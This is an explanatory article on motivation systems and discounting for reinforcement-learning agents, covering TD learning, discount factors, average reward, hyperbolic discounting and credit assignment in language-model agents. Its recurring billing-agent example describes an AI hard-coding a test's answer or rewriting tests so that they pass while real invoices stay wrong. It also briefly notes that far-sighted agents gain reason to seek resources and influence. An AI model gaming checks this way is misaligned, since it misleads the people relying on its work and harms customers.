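# Designing motivation systems with multiple time horizons for goal-directed AI agents

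## Rewards, learned values and time horizons

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its motivation system is everything in its design and training that determines what it tries to achieve, including how it weighs results it can get soon against results that take longer. Designers control that weighing only indirectly, usually through reinforcement learning. The agent acts, a scoring rule turns what happened into a number (the reward), and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Psychologists, neuroscientists and economists studied reward and delay in people and animals long before anyone built such agents, and agent designers borrow from all three fields.

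Suppose a company puts an agent in charge of its billing software for six months. An automatic test fails because the software rounds certain invoices incorrectly. Finding the cause would take the agent a few days. Or it could spend two minutes adding a line of code that returns the right answer only for the invoice in the test. The test would pass, but incorrect invoices would still go out at the end of the month. The agent's choice depends on whether and how this later harm affects its decision.

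### The basic vocabulary

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard textbook account of the field. The agent's *state* is its situation at one step, described fully enough that earlier history adds nothing to a prediction of what comes next: here the code, the test results and the open bug reports. An *action* is anything the agent can do from there, such as editing a file. The *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. After each action the *reward function* produces a reward, r. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some point on, where each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1:

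return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The agent cannot know its return in advance, so it learns a *value function*, V(s), which estimates how much return will follow from state s if the agent keeps to its policy. ("Value" has no moral sense here.) A good value function could give a low value to a state in which a test passes, if that state usually leads to problems later.

### Learning a value from the next value

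The obvious way to learn V(s) is to wait until the end, add up what came, and move the estimate towards the total. Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, doesn't wait. It rests on Bellman's equation, which is a consistency condition: on average, the value of a state should equal the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), turns the condition into a learning rule:

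V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the state that follows s. The bracketed term is the TD error, the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better-informed one. The learning rate α is the fraction of that gap that each update closes.

Suppose the billing agent always takes the shortcut. From the state "bug open" it moves to "bug hidden" and earns 1, because the test passes. From "bug hidden" it moves to the end of the month and earns −10, because the invoices are wrong. Let γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, with both values starting at 0. On the first pass, V(bug open) becomes 0 + 0.5 × [1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0] = 0.5, and V(bug hidden) becomes 0 + 0.5 × [−10 − 0] = −5. On the second pass, the update for "bug open" uses this −5, so V(bug open) becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × [1 + 0.9 × (−5) − 0.5] = −1.5.

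| After pass | V(bug open) | V(bug hidden) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −5 |
| 2 | −1.5 | −7.5 |
| 3 | −3.6 | −8.75 |
| many | −8 | −10 |

After one pass, the shortcut still looks mildly good because the loss has only reached "bug hidden". The loss reaches the moment of choice on the second pass. If hundreds of steps separated the patch from the invoices, this one-step rule would need hundreds of passes to carry any of the loss back to that choice, and discounting at 0.9 would shrink it to almost nothing. If every training run stops before the end of the month, the −10 never enters an update and V(bug open) settles at 1.

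Despite that slowness, TD methods have advantages over waiting for the outcome. Sutton argued in 1988 that they spread the computation out over time, need less storage, and make better predictions from the same experience than the conventional method. The best-known early example of TD learning was Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which corrected its evaluation of one position by comparing it with its evaluation of the next.

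V scores situations, so it doesn't by itself tell an agent which action to take. The usual solution is the Q function, Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. If the proper repair earns 0 at first and then 2 when correct invoices go out, its Q is 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The shortcut's Q is −8, so an agent that has learned both values chooses the repair.

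### The reward function is not the motivation

None of this settles what the agent wants. A reward function is executable code, or sometimes a trained model that scores behaviour. For the billing agent, it might be a few lines that run the tests and return 1 if they pass. A description of the agent's motivation, by contrast, is normally in plain words, such as that the agent wants customers to get correct bills, wants the tests to pass, or wants its supervisor to think well of it. A designer can't paste the first of these descriptions into the training code, because "customers get correct bills" is not a variable the code can read. Somebody would have to work out which patterns in the agent's learned picture of the world represent customers and bills, and there is no reliable way to do that.

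All three motivations can earn identical rewards. If the tests catch every fault and the supervisor sees everything, an agent with any of the three writes decent code, and the rewards do not favour one motivation over another during training. The motivations lead to different behaviour when a shortcut would go unnoticed.

The code can also score the wrong thing. An agent that rewrites the tests so that they always pass earns the same reward as one that fixes the program, which is a standard example of reward hacking. But even a reward function that made no mistakes in training could leave the agent with an aim other than the intended one. The agent uses its learned value function to evaluate a plan, and the reward function scores the plan only after the agent has carried it out. The learned estimates predict reward fairly well in the kinds of situation that training covered, but they are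 guesses for a plan unlike any of those. Correcting the estimates afterwards helps the agent judge later plans, but that is too late if the first plan did harm that nobody can undo.

Some safety proposals largely set aside the distinction between reward and learned values. Designers look for a reward that would make a reward-maximizing agent behave well, then rely on training to produce an agent that maximizes reward. Anyone who hopes to write the desired motivation out in full as code would need to explain why they shouldn't give that code directly to the agent's planner and skip reinforcement learning.

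Delay makes the gap wider. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for language models optimized for their users' well-being, explains that the outcome that matters is late and hard to observe, so developers train models on denser proxy rewards such as engagement or helpfulness, and the models get very good at those. In a conversation, rewarding each turn favours staying agreeable and prolonging the exchange. The paper cites a reported case in which a user asked for sanity checks and admitted to mounting stress, and the assistant worked both into the story it was telling. One case is weak evidence, but the mechanism doesn't depend on it, and it closely fits the billing agent. On the day of a patch, designers can't yet tell whether the code will still be easy to change in six months, so they reward passing today's tests.

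### Three places where a time horizon enters

"Time horizon" can mean at least three things in a system like this, and they can vary independently.

The designer sets the discount factor γ in the objective, and 1/(1 − γ) gives a rough *effective horizon* of ten steps at γ = 0.9 and a hundred at 0.99. In TD learning, γ is applied only when comparing neighbouring steps, so an agent can have a long horizon without any machinery for looking far ahead. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, found what looks like the same arrangement in mice. They used light to drive a group of neurons in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward, and recorded the dopamine neurons that receive their signals. The dopamine neurons responded mainly to changes in the input, with a quick positive part and a delayed negative part. The balance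 between the two amounts to a discount factor, which they estimated at 0.53 per second. One earlier estimate from another experiment nearly matched this, but another was around 0.9, so the number is far from settled.

The *optimization horizon* is the number of steps of later reward that training counts when judging an action. *MONA* (2025) explains that ordinary reinforcement learning trains for the sum of current and future rewards, so an action can earn credit for what it makes possible later. The paper develops a short-sighted alternative in which only the action's own reward counts. The optimization horizon is a separate setting from γ. A designer can leave γ at 1, which means no discounting, and still cut off every training run after a day, in which case the billing agent never learns from any invoice.

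*Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) gives some idea of how a cut-off affects agents in practice. It used reinforcement learning to train web-browsing agents on WebArena, a collection of tasks on replica websites, with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 steps per attempt. With a limit of 5, the agent learned fast but then got worse with more training, and in tests it often stopped early with plenty of steps left. With a limit of 20, it learned slowly, because it is hard to tell which steps in a long attempt contributed to the result, but after several rounds it began to produce more robust policies. The longer limit helped on a content-management site, where the agent has to explore, but made little difference on a Reddit-style forum. Short attempts also yield fewer successes and less training data, so part of the effect may not be due to foresight.

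The *goal horizon* is how far into the future a trained agent cares about outcomes. Neither γ nor the length of the training runs determines it. An agent trained only on one-day jobs could end up wanting the billing system to work well next year, perhaps because clean code earned reward on most of those days. Training over whole quarters could also produce an agent that cares only about passing a test this afternoon, if passing tests always coincided with good quarterly results. Because the goal horizon is a property of the agent's motivation, researchers can't determine it from the training code and have to infer it from the agent's behavior, ideally in cases where the near and far outcomes conflict.

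### Language-model agents and the length of their tasks

The most capable general-purpose agents are language models with access to tools. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast amount of mostly human writing, and so learns much about how people describe aims, plans and deadlines. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Most of the standard reinforcement learning terms apply directly to these models. The state is the text so far, including instructions and tool output; the action is the next piece of text, or a whole command; and the policy is the model itself. There is not always a value function, since some widely used methods instead compare the scores of several attempts at the same task.

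AI companies have aimed much of this training at programming and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that a machine can easily check whether answers in these fields are correct. This focus favours tasks whose results can be checked quickly. A test suite returns a result in minutes, but there is no equivalent check for whether a codebase will be easy to work on months later.

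The usual measure of what these agents can do is also called a time horizon, and it comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on each task, then fits a curve of the model's success rate against the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures difficulty. It doesn't measure how long an agent runs, since agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do, and it has no direct bearing on how far ahead the agent cares about outcomes.

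When METR introduced the time-horizon measure in March 2025, leading models had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling about every 3.6 months. But hours are an uneven scale of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so getting from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above half an hour the usual assumption holds fairly well, which is some reassurance about the recent growth.

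Agents do worse on real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents independently completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate was 35%. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, treats figures like these as refuting the benchmark trend. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and that projections from METR's benchmark at the same success rate are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

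METR had warned about part of that gap. Its timings come from people new to the code, so someone who knows the project would finish a "two-hour" task faster. Naam estimates this effect at up to tenfold, which still leaves a factor of three or four unexplained. Messiness probably accounts for some of the rest, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, unlike most real jobs. The 27 hours are a fair measure of what agents can do when someone has already made the problem self-contained and defined success.

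Six months of software maintenance is hard to place on this scale. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because the problems are independent. If every bug report were independent too, the billing agent's six months would be a series of short tasks, many of which agents can already do. But shortcuts make the tasks depend on each other. A fault the agent hides in January changes what the March bug reports are about, and whoever works on them has to know what happened in January.

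## How a single discount factor trades near rewards against far ones

Most reinforcement learning applies one discount factor, γ, to all of an agent's rewards. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value, and one 500 steps away keeps less than 1%. The effective horizon is the sum of all the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps in this case. This measure is rough, since 37% of the total weight lies beyond step 100.

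These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how long a step is. If the billing agent takes one step a day, γ = 0.99 gives a fault that surfaces in six months 16% of the weight it would have today. If the agent takes a hundred steps a day, the same γ gives a fault that surfaces tomorrow 37% of that weight, and one that surfaces in a week almost none.

Weighting rewards with a single discount factor is called exponential discounting. The relative weight of two rewards depends only on the time between them. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, a reward on day 31 counts 0.99 times as much as one on day 30, whether the agent compares them on day 1 or day 29. This makes the agent's preferences time-consistent. Other discount curves can produce preference reversals, in which the agent abandons its plan as the rewards get closer.

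### Two forks and three gridworlds

*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives two small examples of how γ changes a choice. In both, an agent at a fork can go left and collect a reward of 10 immediately. In the "hazard" fork, the right branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50, so its discounted value is 50γ − 50γ². In the "jackpot" fork, the right branch gives a reward of 200 after a delay, and its discounted value is 200γ⁴.

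| γ | Hazard: value of right | Choice | Jackpot: value of right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | left | 0.32 | left |
| 0.4 | 12 | right | 5.12 | left |
| 0.6 | 12 | right | 25.92 | right |
| 0.8 | 8 | left | 81.92 | right |
| 1.0 | 0 | left | 200 | right |

In the jackpot fork, as one would expect, the agent becomes patient enough to wait once γ passes about 0.47. More surprisingly, in the hazard fork it goes right only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72; a more short-sighted or more far-sighted agent takes the 10. At γ = 0.5, the gain of 50 counts for 25 and the loss that follows counts for only 12.5, so the agent takes a branch whose rewards add up to zero. A designer who gradually raises γ to make an agent more prudent could therefore make its choices worse before they improve, at least where a gain comes before a loss, as with the billing agent's shortcut.

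The paper's experiments don't support setting γ as high as possible, even though any γ above 0.72 picks the branch with the larger total in both forks. Samiei and colleagues trained simple agents, which store a separate value for each action in each situation, at ten discount factors with effective horizons from 2 steps to infinity. They judged the agents mainly by total undiscounted reward.

In a foraging task, with 40 items to collect on a 25 × 25 grid, horizons of 16 and 32 steps did best. When the agent had to reach a single goal worth 40 while avoiding lava, the best horizons lay between 32 and 512 steps. The last task had four rooms, small rewards in each, and a jackpot that disappeared after a time limit; 128 steps did best there, horizons from 32 steps up were competitive, and anything longer than 128 did substantially worse. Scattering the foraging items more widely moved the best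 horizon from 16 steps to 32, and making them rarer also favoured longer horizons. These are small grids and five runs per setting, so the exact numbers won't transfer to other agents. But the agents with γ = 1 were training on exactly the quantity that the experimenters measured, and they still didn't come out on top. (The paper's own remedy is to learn at several horizons and mix them.)

### Three readings of γ

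Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, list several reasons for discounting. One is purely technical. Without discounting, an endless stream of rewards can add up to infinity. Avoiding this requires γ to be below 1 but doesn't determine how far below. Three other interpretations of γ do help determine its value, but they lead to different values.

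γ can express a preference. Somebody would rather have a result sooner, and γ records how much rather. The way to set it is to ask whoever the agent works for. An owner who discounts money at 5% a year needs a daily γ of about 0.9999, which is an effective horizon of some twenty years. How well the agent learns at that setting has no bearing on whether the number is right.

γ can also be a chance of survival. Suppose that rewards count in full but that each day carries a 0.2% risk of the whole project ending. The probability of still being there to collect a reward after k days is 0.998ᵏ, so the expected undiscounted total equals the discounted sum at γ = 0.998. Here the designer should estimate γ from records of how often such projects end. A fixed γ is correct only if the risk is constant and known. A contract that will certainly end on day 180 has a survival chance of 1 until then and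 0 afterwards, and no single γ fits that. The reading also assumes that the reward disappears when the process stops. If the company replaces the billing agent in March, customers still get the wrong invoices in April, and a discount based on the agent's own survival would wrongly shrink that harm.

Lastly, a designer can use γ to stabilize learning. Each learned value depends on the estimated values of later states, and a lower γ limits how far errors in those estimates spread. The designer tries several settings and keeps the one that scores best on the real objective, as in the gridworlds. For the billing agent, that might be a horizon of a month, for reasons unrelated to what the owner wants or how long the project will last.

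In practice, one number often has to serve all three purposes. A designer who lowers γ to stabilise training also makes the agent give less weight to later harm, unless another part of the design corrects for this. Raising γ carries its own risk, since a far-sighted agent generally has more reason to acquire resources and influence.

### When γ approaches 1

Setting γ = 1 is mathematically sound if every attempt has a fixed end, because a finite number of rewards has a finite sum. It can fail for continuing tasks with no natural end, such as managing a warehouse's stock. Earning 1 a day forever and earning 2 a day forever both add up to infinity, so the undiscounted sum can't rank them.

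Raising γ to just below 1 is the obvious way to make an agent give more weight to distant rewards, but most algorithms become unstable as γ nears 1. Take one policy that earns 1 every day and another that earns 20 every tenth day and nothing in between. The second earns twice as much over the long run. From the first day, however, the steady policy has the higher discounted value at γ = 0.8 (5 against 3), and the order changes only above about 0.87. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) explains that such a threshold exists in general. Above it, the same policy, called a Blackwell-optimal policy, stays optimal all the way to 1. But the threshold depends on how long actions take to have their effects, which nobody knows in advance. Learning becomes unstable near 1 partly because values grow so large. At γ = 0.999, a steady income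 of 1 per step has a value of 1,000, and the learner has to detect the effect of a single action against that background.

Falling short of the threshold can lead to poor results. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) has an example with a goal five steps away.

The five steps to the goal carry penalties of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while staying put carries a penalty of 1 per step forever. Without discounting, the total penalty is 15 for the trip and infinite for staying put. At a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are 11.4 for the trip and 10 for staying put, so the optimal policy never reaches the goal.

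### The average-reward alternative

Naik, Sutton and colleagues prefer to drop discounting in continuing tasks and maximise the average reward per step. This average is the sum, over all states, of the reward a policy earns in each state multiplied by the long-run fraction of time it spends there. The policy that earns 20 every tenth day averages 2 per day and the steady one averages 1, so comparing them doesn't require choosing γ.

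One argument against discounting starts from the usual definition of an optimal policy, which is a policy whose discounted value is at least as high as any other's in every state. Such a policy always exists when an agent can store a separate choice for each state. But a neural network can't represent every possible policy, so improving its behaviour in one situation may worsen it in another. Two policies may then each have the higher value in some states, and the definition doesn't rank them.

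To rank policies, the designer has to weight the states. Putting all the weight on the starting state favours early rewards, even though the agent may run indefinitely. Weighting each state by how often the policy visits it seems more sensible, but then γ no longer affects the ranking. If the starting state follows the policy's long-run distribution, so does every later state, and the expected reward is the same average r̄ at every step. The discounted sum is then r̄/(1 − γ), so a policy that maximises it at one γ maximises it at all of them. In practice, γ still changes what common algorithms such as Q-learning learn, because they choose the action with the highest discounted value in the current state rather than optimising this sum.

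The argument against γ is strong when γ is a learning device, but much weaker when it expresses a preference. An owner who cares more about this year than about 2040 has a reason to favour the early part of the agent's life. Average reward also has a serious weakness, because anything that happens only a finite number of times contributes nothing to a long-run average. An agent could delete a year of customer records on its first day without changing its score, as long as its later income was unaffected. For a six-month job where one-off damage is possible, an undiscounted sum over the six months seems the better choice.

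### Discounts that vary by state

γ doesn't have to be constant. If each state has its own discount, the return becomes

return = r₁ + γ(s₁)r₂ + γ(s₁)γ(s₂)r₃ + …

where s₁ is the state after the first action. An ordinary task with an end is a special case, with γ = 1 everywhere except at the final state, where it is 0. On the survival reading, γ(s) is the chance of continuing from state s, so a risky state gets a lower discount factor than a safe one.

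The agent can exploit this flexibility, because it influences its discount by choosing where to go. If a loss of 10 lies ahead, ten steps through states with γ = 0.9 discount it to about 3.5. Unless going through those states makes the loss less likely, the agent's return improves only because the loss is delayed.

In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) used a discount factor to encourage language models to solve mathematics problems with less written reasoning. They multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ once for each reasoning token (a token is a small piece of text), but did not discount for tokens in the final answer. When they discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on a set of school problems fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, partly because the model dropped zeros from long numbers.

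In their theory, when γ is close enough to 1, the best policy takes the shortest route among those with the highest chance of success. Suppose one policy succeeds 90% of the time in 200 tokens and another succeeds 88% of the time in 100. At γ = 0.9999, the more accurate policy scores higher, 0.88 to 0.87. At 0.999, the shorter one does, 0.80 to 0.74. In the experiments, one 7-billion-parameter model cut the length of its answers to the school problems by 22% with no change in accuracy. Because the researchers picked γ by requiring that accuracy not fall in training, the result shows that a suitable value exists for these problems. Other values reduced accuracy.

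### What language-model training uses

That work is an exception. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, finds that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ = 1. Every response ends, so the sum of rewards stays finite, and there is usually a single reward at the end, which γ = 1 credits in full to every step. Lower values would be hard to use token by token. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on hard competition problems. At γ = 0.999 per token, the first token of such an answer would receive about a ten-billionth of the reward.

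Agent training often uses the same default. *EPO* (2025) trains agents on text-based household and science tasks with γ = 1, and all turns share the final result. A turn is one model output, such as a command, followed by the environment's response. Even without a discount, reward that would arrive after the attempt ends is not counted.

Some developers do discount by turn, usually to get the agent to take fewer steps. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes a search agent that earns, at step i of a correct attempt with T steps, the final reward times γ^(T−i), so early steps earn more when the attempt is short.

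The best evidence on whether this is wise comes from Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*. They trained models of three sizes on AppWorld, where an agent carries out requests across several simulated apps, and compared γ = 0.95 per turn with γ = 1. Removing the discount raised the share of completed tasks by about 3 percentage points for the smallest model, 10 for the middle one and 13 for the largest. With the discount, ten extra turns cut an early turn's share of the final reward by 40%, whether or not the task needed them, an effect they call a "length tax". The two smaller models learned to finish in fewer turns with the discount, and it reduced completion mainly on medium and hard tasks. Results varied much more between the three training runs with the discount than without it, but removing it helped at every model size.

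A much lower γ can work when rewards arrive along the way. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write fast code for graphics processors over several rounds of revision, scoring the program from each round for correctness and speed. Crediting each round with only its own score failed to reward poor early drafts that led to good programs, and giving every round the best score of the attempt ignored what each had contributed. They instead credited each round with a discounted sum of its own and later scores. Over eight rounds, γ = 0.4 did better than 0.8. A γ of 0.4 gives an effective horizon of under two rounds, which would work badly on AppWorld with only a final reward, but here each round gave a useful score.

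### Assigning credit over long tasks

Setting γ = 1 avoids penalizing longer attempts, but it doesn't help identify which actions caused the result. According to Zhang, agent attempts typically take 10 to more than 100 turns and often use over 100,000 tokens. GRPO, a common method that compares several attempts at the same task, gives every token in an attempt the same credit. If turn 3 contains the one fatal mistake, dozens of sound turns after it receive the same penalty, and if all the attempts fail, the model learns nothing from the task.

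Ma and colleagues get more information from the tests that decide success by running them after every turn. In one example, the agent must move a wake-up alarm and switch off two others. An attempt that only reads the list of alarms and one that completes two of the three changes both fail, so GRPO scores both 0. The new method rewards each turn for the change in the fraction of tests passed, so the second attempt scores 0.33, and the credit goes to the turns that made the changes. With this method, the smallest model completed 71.5% of the standard test tasks, compared with 67.5% for the best method that used only final results. For the largest model, the two methods' results were nearly the same. Adding the same partial score to the whole attempt, without assigning it to particular turns, brought no consistent gain.

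Other developers go back to a learned value function. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model trained with one. The value function lets the developers penalise a single bad tool call, or a patch that makes things worse, without penalising the whole attempt. During training it also receives test results that the agent doesn't. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) separates two decisions that many methods combine: how much credit to give an action, and how to divide that credit among the action's tokens.

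All of these methods are limited in what they can learn from records of past attempts. Zhang proves that a log of text, actions and rewards may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt, if something outside the log influenced both the choice and the result. The reliable test is to restore the exact situation, try a different action and compare the outcomes. For the billing agent, a company could restore January's version of the code and make the proper repair, but it would be much harder to restore the customers, their payments and everything else that the wrong invoices affected.

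## Hyperbolic discounting and preference reversals

People and animals don't seem to discount exponentially. Their choices fit a curve that falls steeply over short delays and flattens over long ones:

V = A/(1 + kD)

Here A is the size of the reward, D is the delay, and k sets how impatient the chooser is. A reward loses half its value at a delay of 1/k. This hyperbolic discounting can lead to preference reversals, and whether those are a defect depends on what produces the discount curve.

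### How researchers measure the curve

Nobody can observe V directly, so researchers look for pairs of rewards that a person finds equally good. In *Discounting of reward sequences*, Zarr, Alexander and Brown (2014) did this with 25 people, nearly all of them students, using hypothetical money. A participant might start with a choice between about $1,500 now and $3,000 in a year. The next immediate offer rose if they chose the later money and fell if they didn't. After 14 choices, the researchers took the midpoint of the narrow range that remained as the indifference point. Seven delays, from three months to seven years, gave seven points on each participant's curve. Some participants hardly discounted at all, and some valued a reward more at a longer delay than at a shorter one.

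A quicker method is a 27-question form that Kris Kirby and colleagues published in 1999. *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?* (2025) gives a typical item, a choice between $80 today and $85 in 157 days. Setting 80 = 85/(1 + 157k) gives k ≈ 0.0004 per day, so anyone who takes the $80 has a higher k. Kirby's control group averaged about 0.013, at which a 77-day delay halves the value of money, and heroin users averaged about 0.025.

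Experimenters have to infer an animal's indifference point from its behaviour. James Mazur (1987), in *An Adjusting Procedure for Studying Delayed Reinforcement*, let pigeons choose between 2 seconds of access to food after a fixed delay and 6 seconds after a longer one. The longer delay grew when a bird kept choosing the larger reward and shrank when it didn't. If the fixed delay increases by 10 seconds, an exponential discounter should tolerate 10 more seconds for the larger reward, while a hyperbolic discounter should tolerate 30 more, because the larger reward is three times the size. The pigeons' behaviour was much closer to the hyperbolic prediction.

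### Why the hyperbola reverses

This example uses k = 0.25 per day, which is far steeper than most people's discounting of money but makes the arithmetic easy. The choice is between a reward of 50 and a reward of 100 that comes six days later. For comparison, the last two columns use exponential discounting with a daily factor of 0.858, which, like the hyperbolic formula, values 100 in six days at 40.

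| Days until the 50 | Hyperbolic: the 50 | Hyperbolic: the 100 | Exponential: the 50 | Exponential: the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.9 | 10 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 14.3 | 20 | 10.9 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 36.8 | 29.5 |
| 0 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 40 |

The hyperbolic chooser prefers the 100 from a month away, is indifferent two days before the 50 arrives, and then takes the 50, even though only the date has changed. An exponential chooser can't reverse its preference this way, because adding s days to both delays multiplies both values by the same γˢ. Under hyperbolic discounting, the extra six days matter much more when the 50 is immediate than when both rewards are a month away.

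If the 50 represents passing a test with a shortcut and the 100 represents the payoff from a proper repair, the billing agent really does intend to make the repair next month, but it ships the shortcut when the time comes.

Researchers test people for present bias by offering the same trade at two different delays. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a large survey dataset, includes lists of choices used to find the smallest immediate payment a person would accept instead of, say, $6 in a week. Other lists offer a corresponding trade with both payments in the future. Someone whose minimum is $5.50 when both payments are in the future but $4.50 when the smaller one is immediate gets a present-bias score of (5.50 − 4.50)/6, or about 0.17.

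### Planning around one's own later choices

Robert Strotz showed in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) that if a reward's weight depends only on how far away it is, only exponential discounting guarantees that today's best plan will still be best tomorrow. He also described several ways a planner with any other discount curve might behave.

A naive planner assumes it will stick to its plan. A naive billing agent schedules a month of proper repairs but takes a shortcut each time a repair comes due, still expecting to do the next one properly. A sophisticated planner predicts its later choices and picks the best plan it will follow. Predicting those choices doesn't always lead to better results. If building a better test suite is worthwhile only when proper repairs follow, an agent that foresees its shortcuts won't build one.

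A precommitting planner changes what it will be able to do later. The billing agent could give a reviewer the power to block next month's shortcut. From 30 days away, the agent values the repair at 10 and the shortcut at 5.9, so it would give up as much as 4.1 units of reward today to get the block.

George Ainslie reported in *Impulse Control in Pigeons* (1974) that some pigeons precommit to waiting for a larger reward. Most birds pecked a key for a small immediate reward on over 95% of trials, although not pecking would have earned a larger one a little later. Ainslie then added a key earlier in the trial that, when pecked, stopped the small-reward key from becoming available. Three of the ten birds learned to peck this earlier key consistently, and they didn't peck it when it had no such effect. Three birds is a small number, but it's hard to see why an animal with time-consistent preferences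 would peck the earlier key.

People have subtler methods than pigeons. In Ainslie's later account, they also direct their attention away from temptation, manage their emotions, and adopt personal rules. A rule such as "never ship a shortcut" ties today's choice to later ones. Suppose the 50-or-100 choice comes up three times, ten days apart. Considered alone, today's choice favours the 50, because the delayed 100 is worth only 40 now. But the three smaller rewards together are worth 50 + 14.3 + 8.3 = 72.6, and the three larger ones are worth 40 + 20 + 13.3 = 73.3, so bundling the choices slightly favours waiting. Bundling wouldn't help an exponential discounter, because the ratio between the two rewards' discounted values is the same in every pair.

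That sum assumes that people discount each reward separately and add up the results. Zarr and colleagues tested this by offering three payments of $1,000 spread over several years. Separate discounting generally fitted the choices better than a rival model in which nearby rewards raise each other's value. The rule also works only if the person believes that giving in today makes giving in later more likely. There is better reason to expect this of a program that runs the same policy every time than of most people.

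Economists often replace the hyperbola with something simpler. In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), David Laibson used the weights

1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, …

where δ is an ordinary discount factor and β, also below 1, is an extra penalty on everything that isn't immediate. This is quasi-hyperbolic discounting. With β = 0.7 and δ very close to 1, 80 now beats 100 tomorrow (80 against 70), but 100 wins once both are a month away (70 against 56). All the inconsistency sits between now and the next period, so most of the mathematics of exponential discounting still applies. Laibson used the model to explain why people put savings into assets that are slow to sell: the delay protects the money from their own later impulses. For an AI agent, the model has an awkward feature. β applies once whether a step lasts a second or a day, so a change in step length changes which rewards count as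 immediate.

### An unknown risk produces the same curve

Peter Sozou showed in *On Hyperbolic Discounting and Uncertain Hazard Rates* (1998) that a chooser with no taste for early rewards can still produce a hyperbola. Suppose that a promised reward may disappear before anyone collects it, at a constant rate of λ per day (the hazard rate). If λ is known, this is the survival reading of γ, and the reward's chance of lasting t days is e^(−λt). If λ is unknown, the chooser has to average over its possible values. Let the belief about λ be an exponential distribution with mean k, so that its density is (1/k)e^(−λ/k). Then

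S(t) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) · (1/k)e^(−λ/k) dλ = (1/k) · 1/(t + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kt)

The curve flattens at long delays because a reward that lasts that long was probably at low risk all along. If the reward still exists after a month, waiting a few more days adds little risk of losing it.

A sensible agent learns from this. Schultheis and colleagues give the updating rule for a broader family of beliefs, and in Sozou's case the expected hazard rate after t days of survival is k/(1 + kt). With k = 0.25 it falls from 0.25 per day to about 0.03 after 30 days. So on day 30, the agent values the 100 due on day 36 at

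100 × S(36)/S(30) = 100 × 8.5/10 = 85

and turns down the 50. It planned to wait and it does wait. S(36)/S(30) is the same number on whatever day the agent computes it, so a reversal is impossible. An agent that forgot it had survived and went back to its original belief would value the 100 at 40 and take the 50.

These two agents give identical answers on day 0, so a questionnaire completed in one sitting can't distinguish them, and a hyperbolic curve on its own doesn't prove irrationality. The experimenter has to ask again later, as Yoram Halevy did in *Time Consistency* (2015). At least half of the participants were time-consistent, yet about a quarter of those had valued the same delay differently within a single session depending on how far away it was. About half of the inconsistent participants had shown no such pattern at the first sitting.

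Sozou's explanation fits Ainslie's pigeons less well. After many trials with reliable food, a bird has little reason to expect the larger reward to vanish. A bird that was only updating a risk estimate would also gain nothing by blocking its own later access to the smaller reward.

### Noisy foresight

Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson offer another explanation in *Myopia and Discounting* (2017). Their decision-maker is perfectly patient and faces no risk of losing the reward, but can only imagine how good a future outcome will be. The imagined value is right on average, and its error grows with distance. Anyone who combines such an estimate with prior expectations should trust it less the further away the outcome is. If the prior expectation is zero and the variance of the error grows in proportion to the delay, the estimate should get the weight

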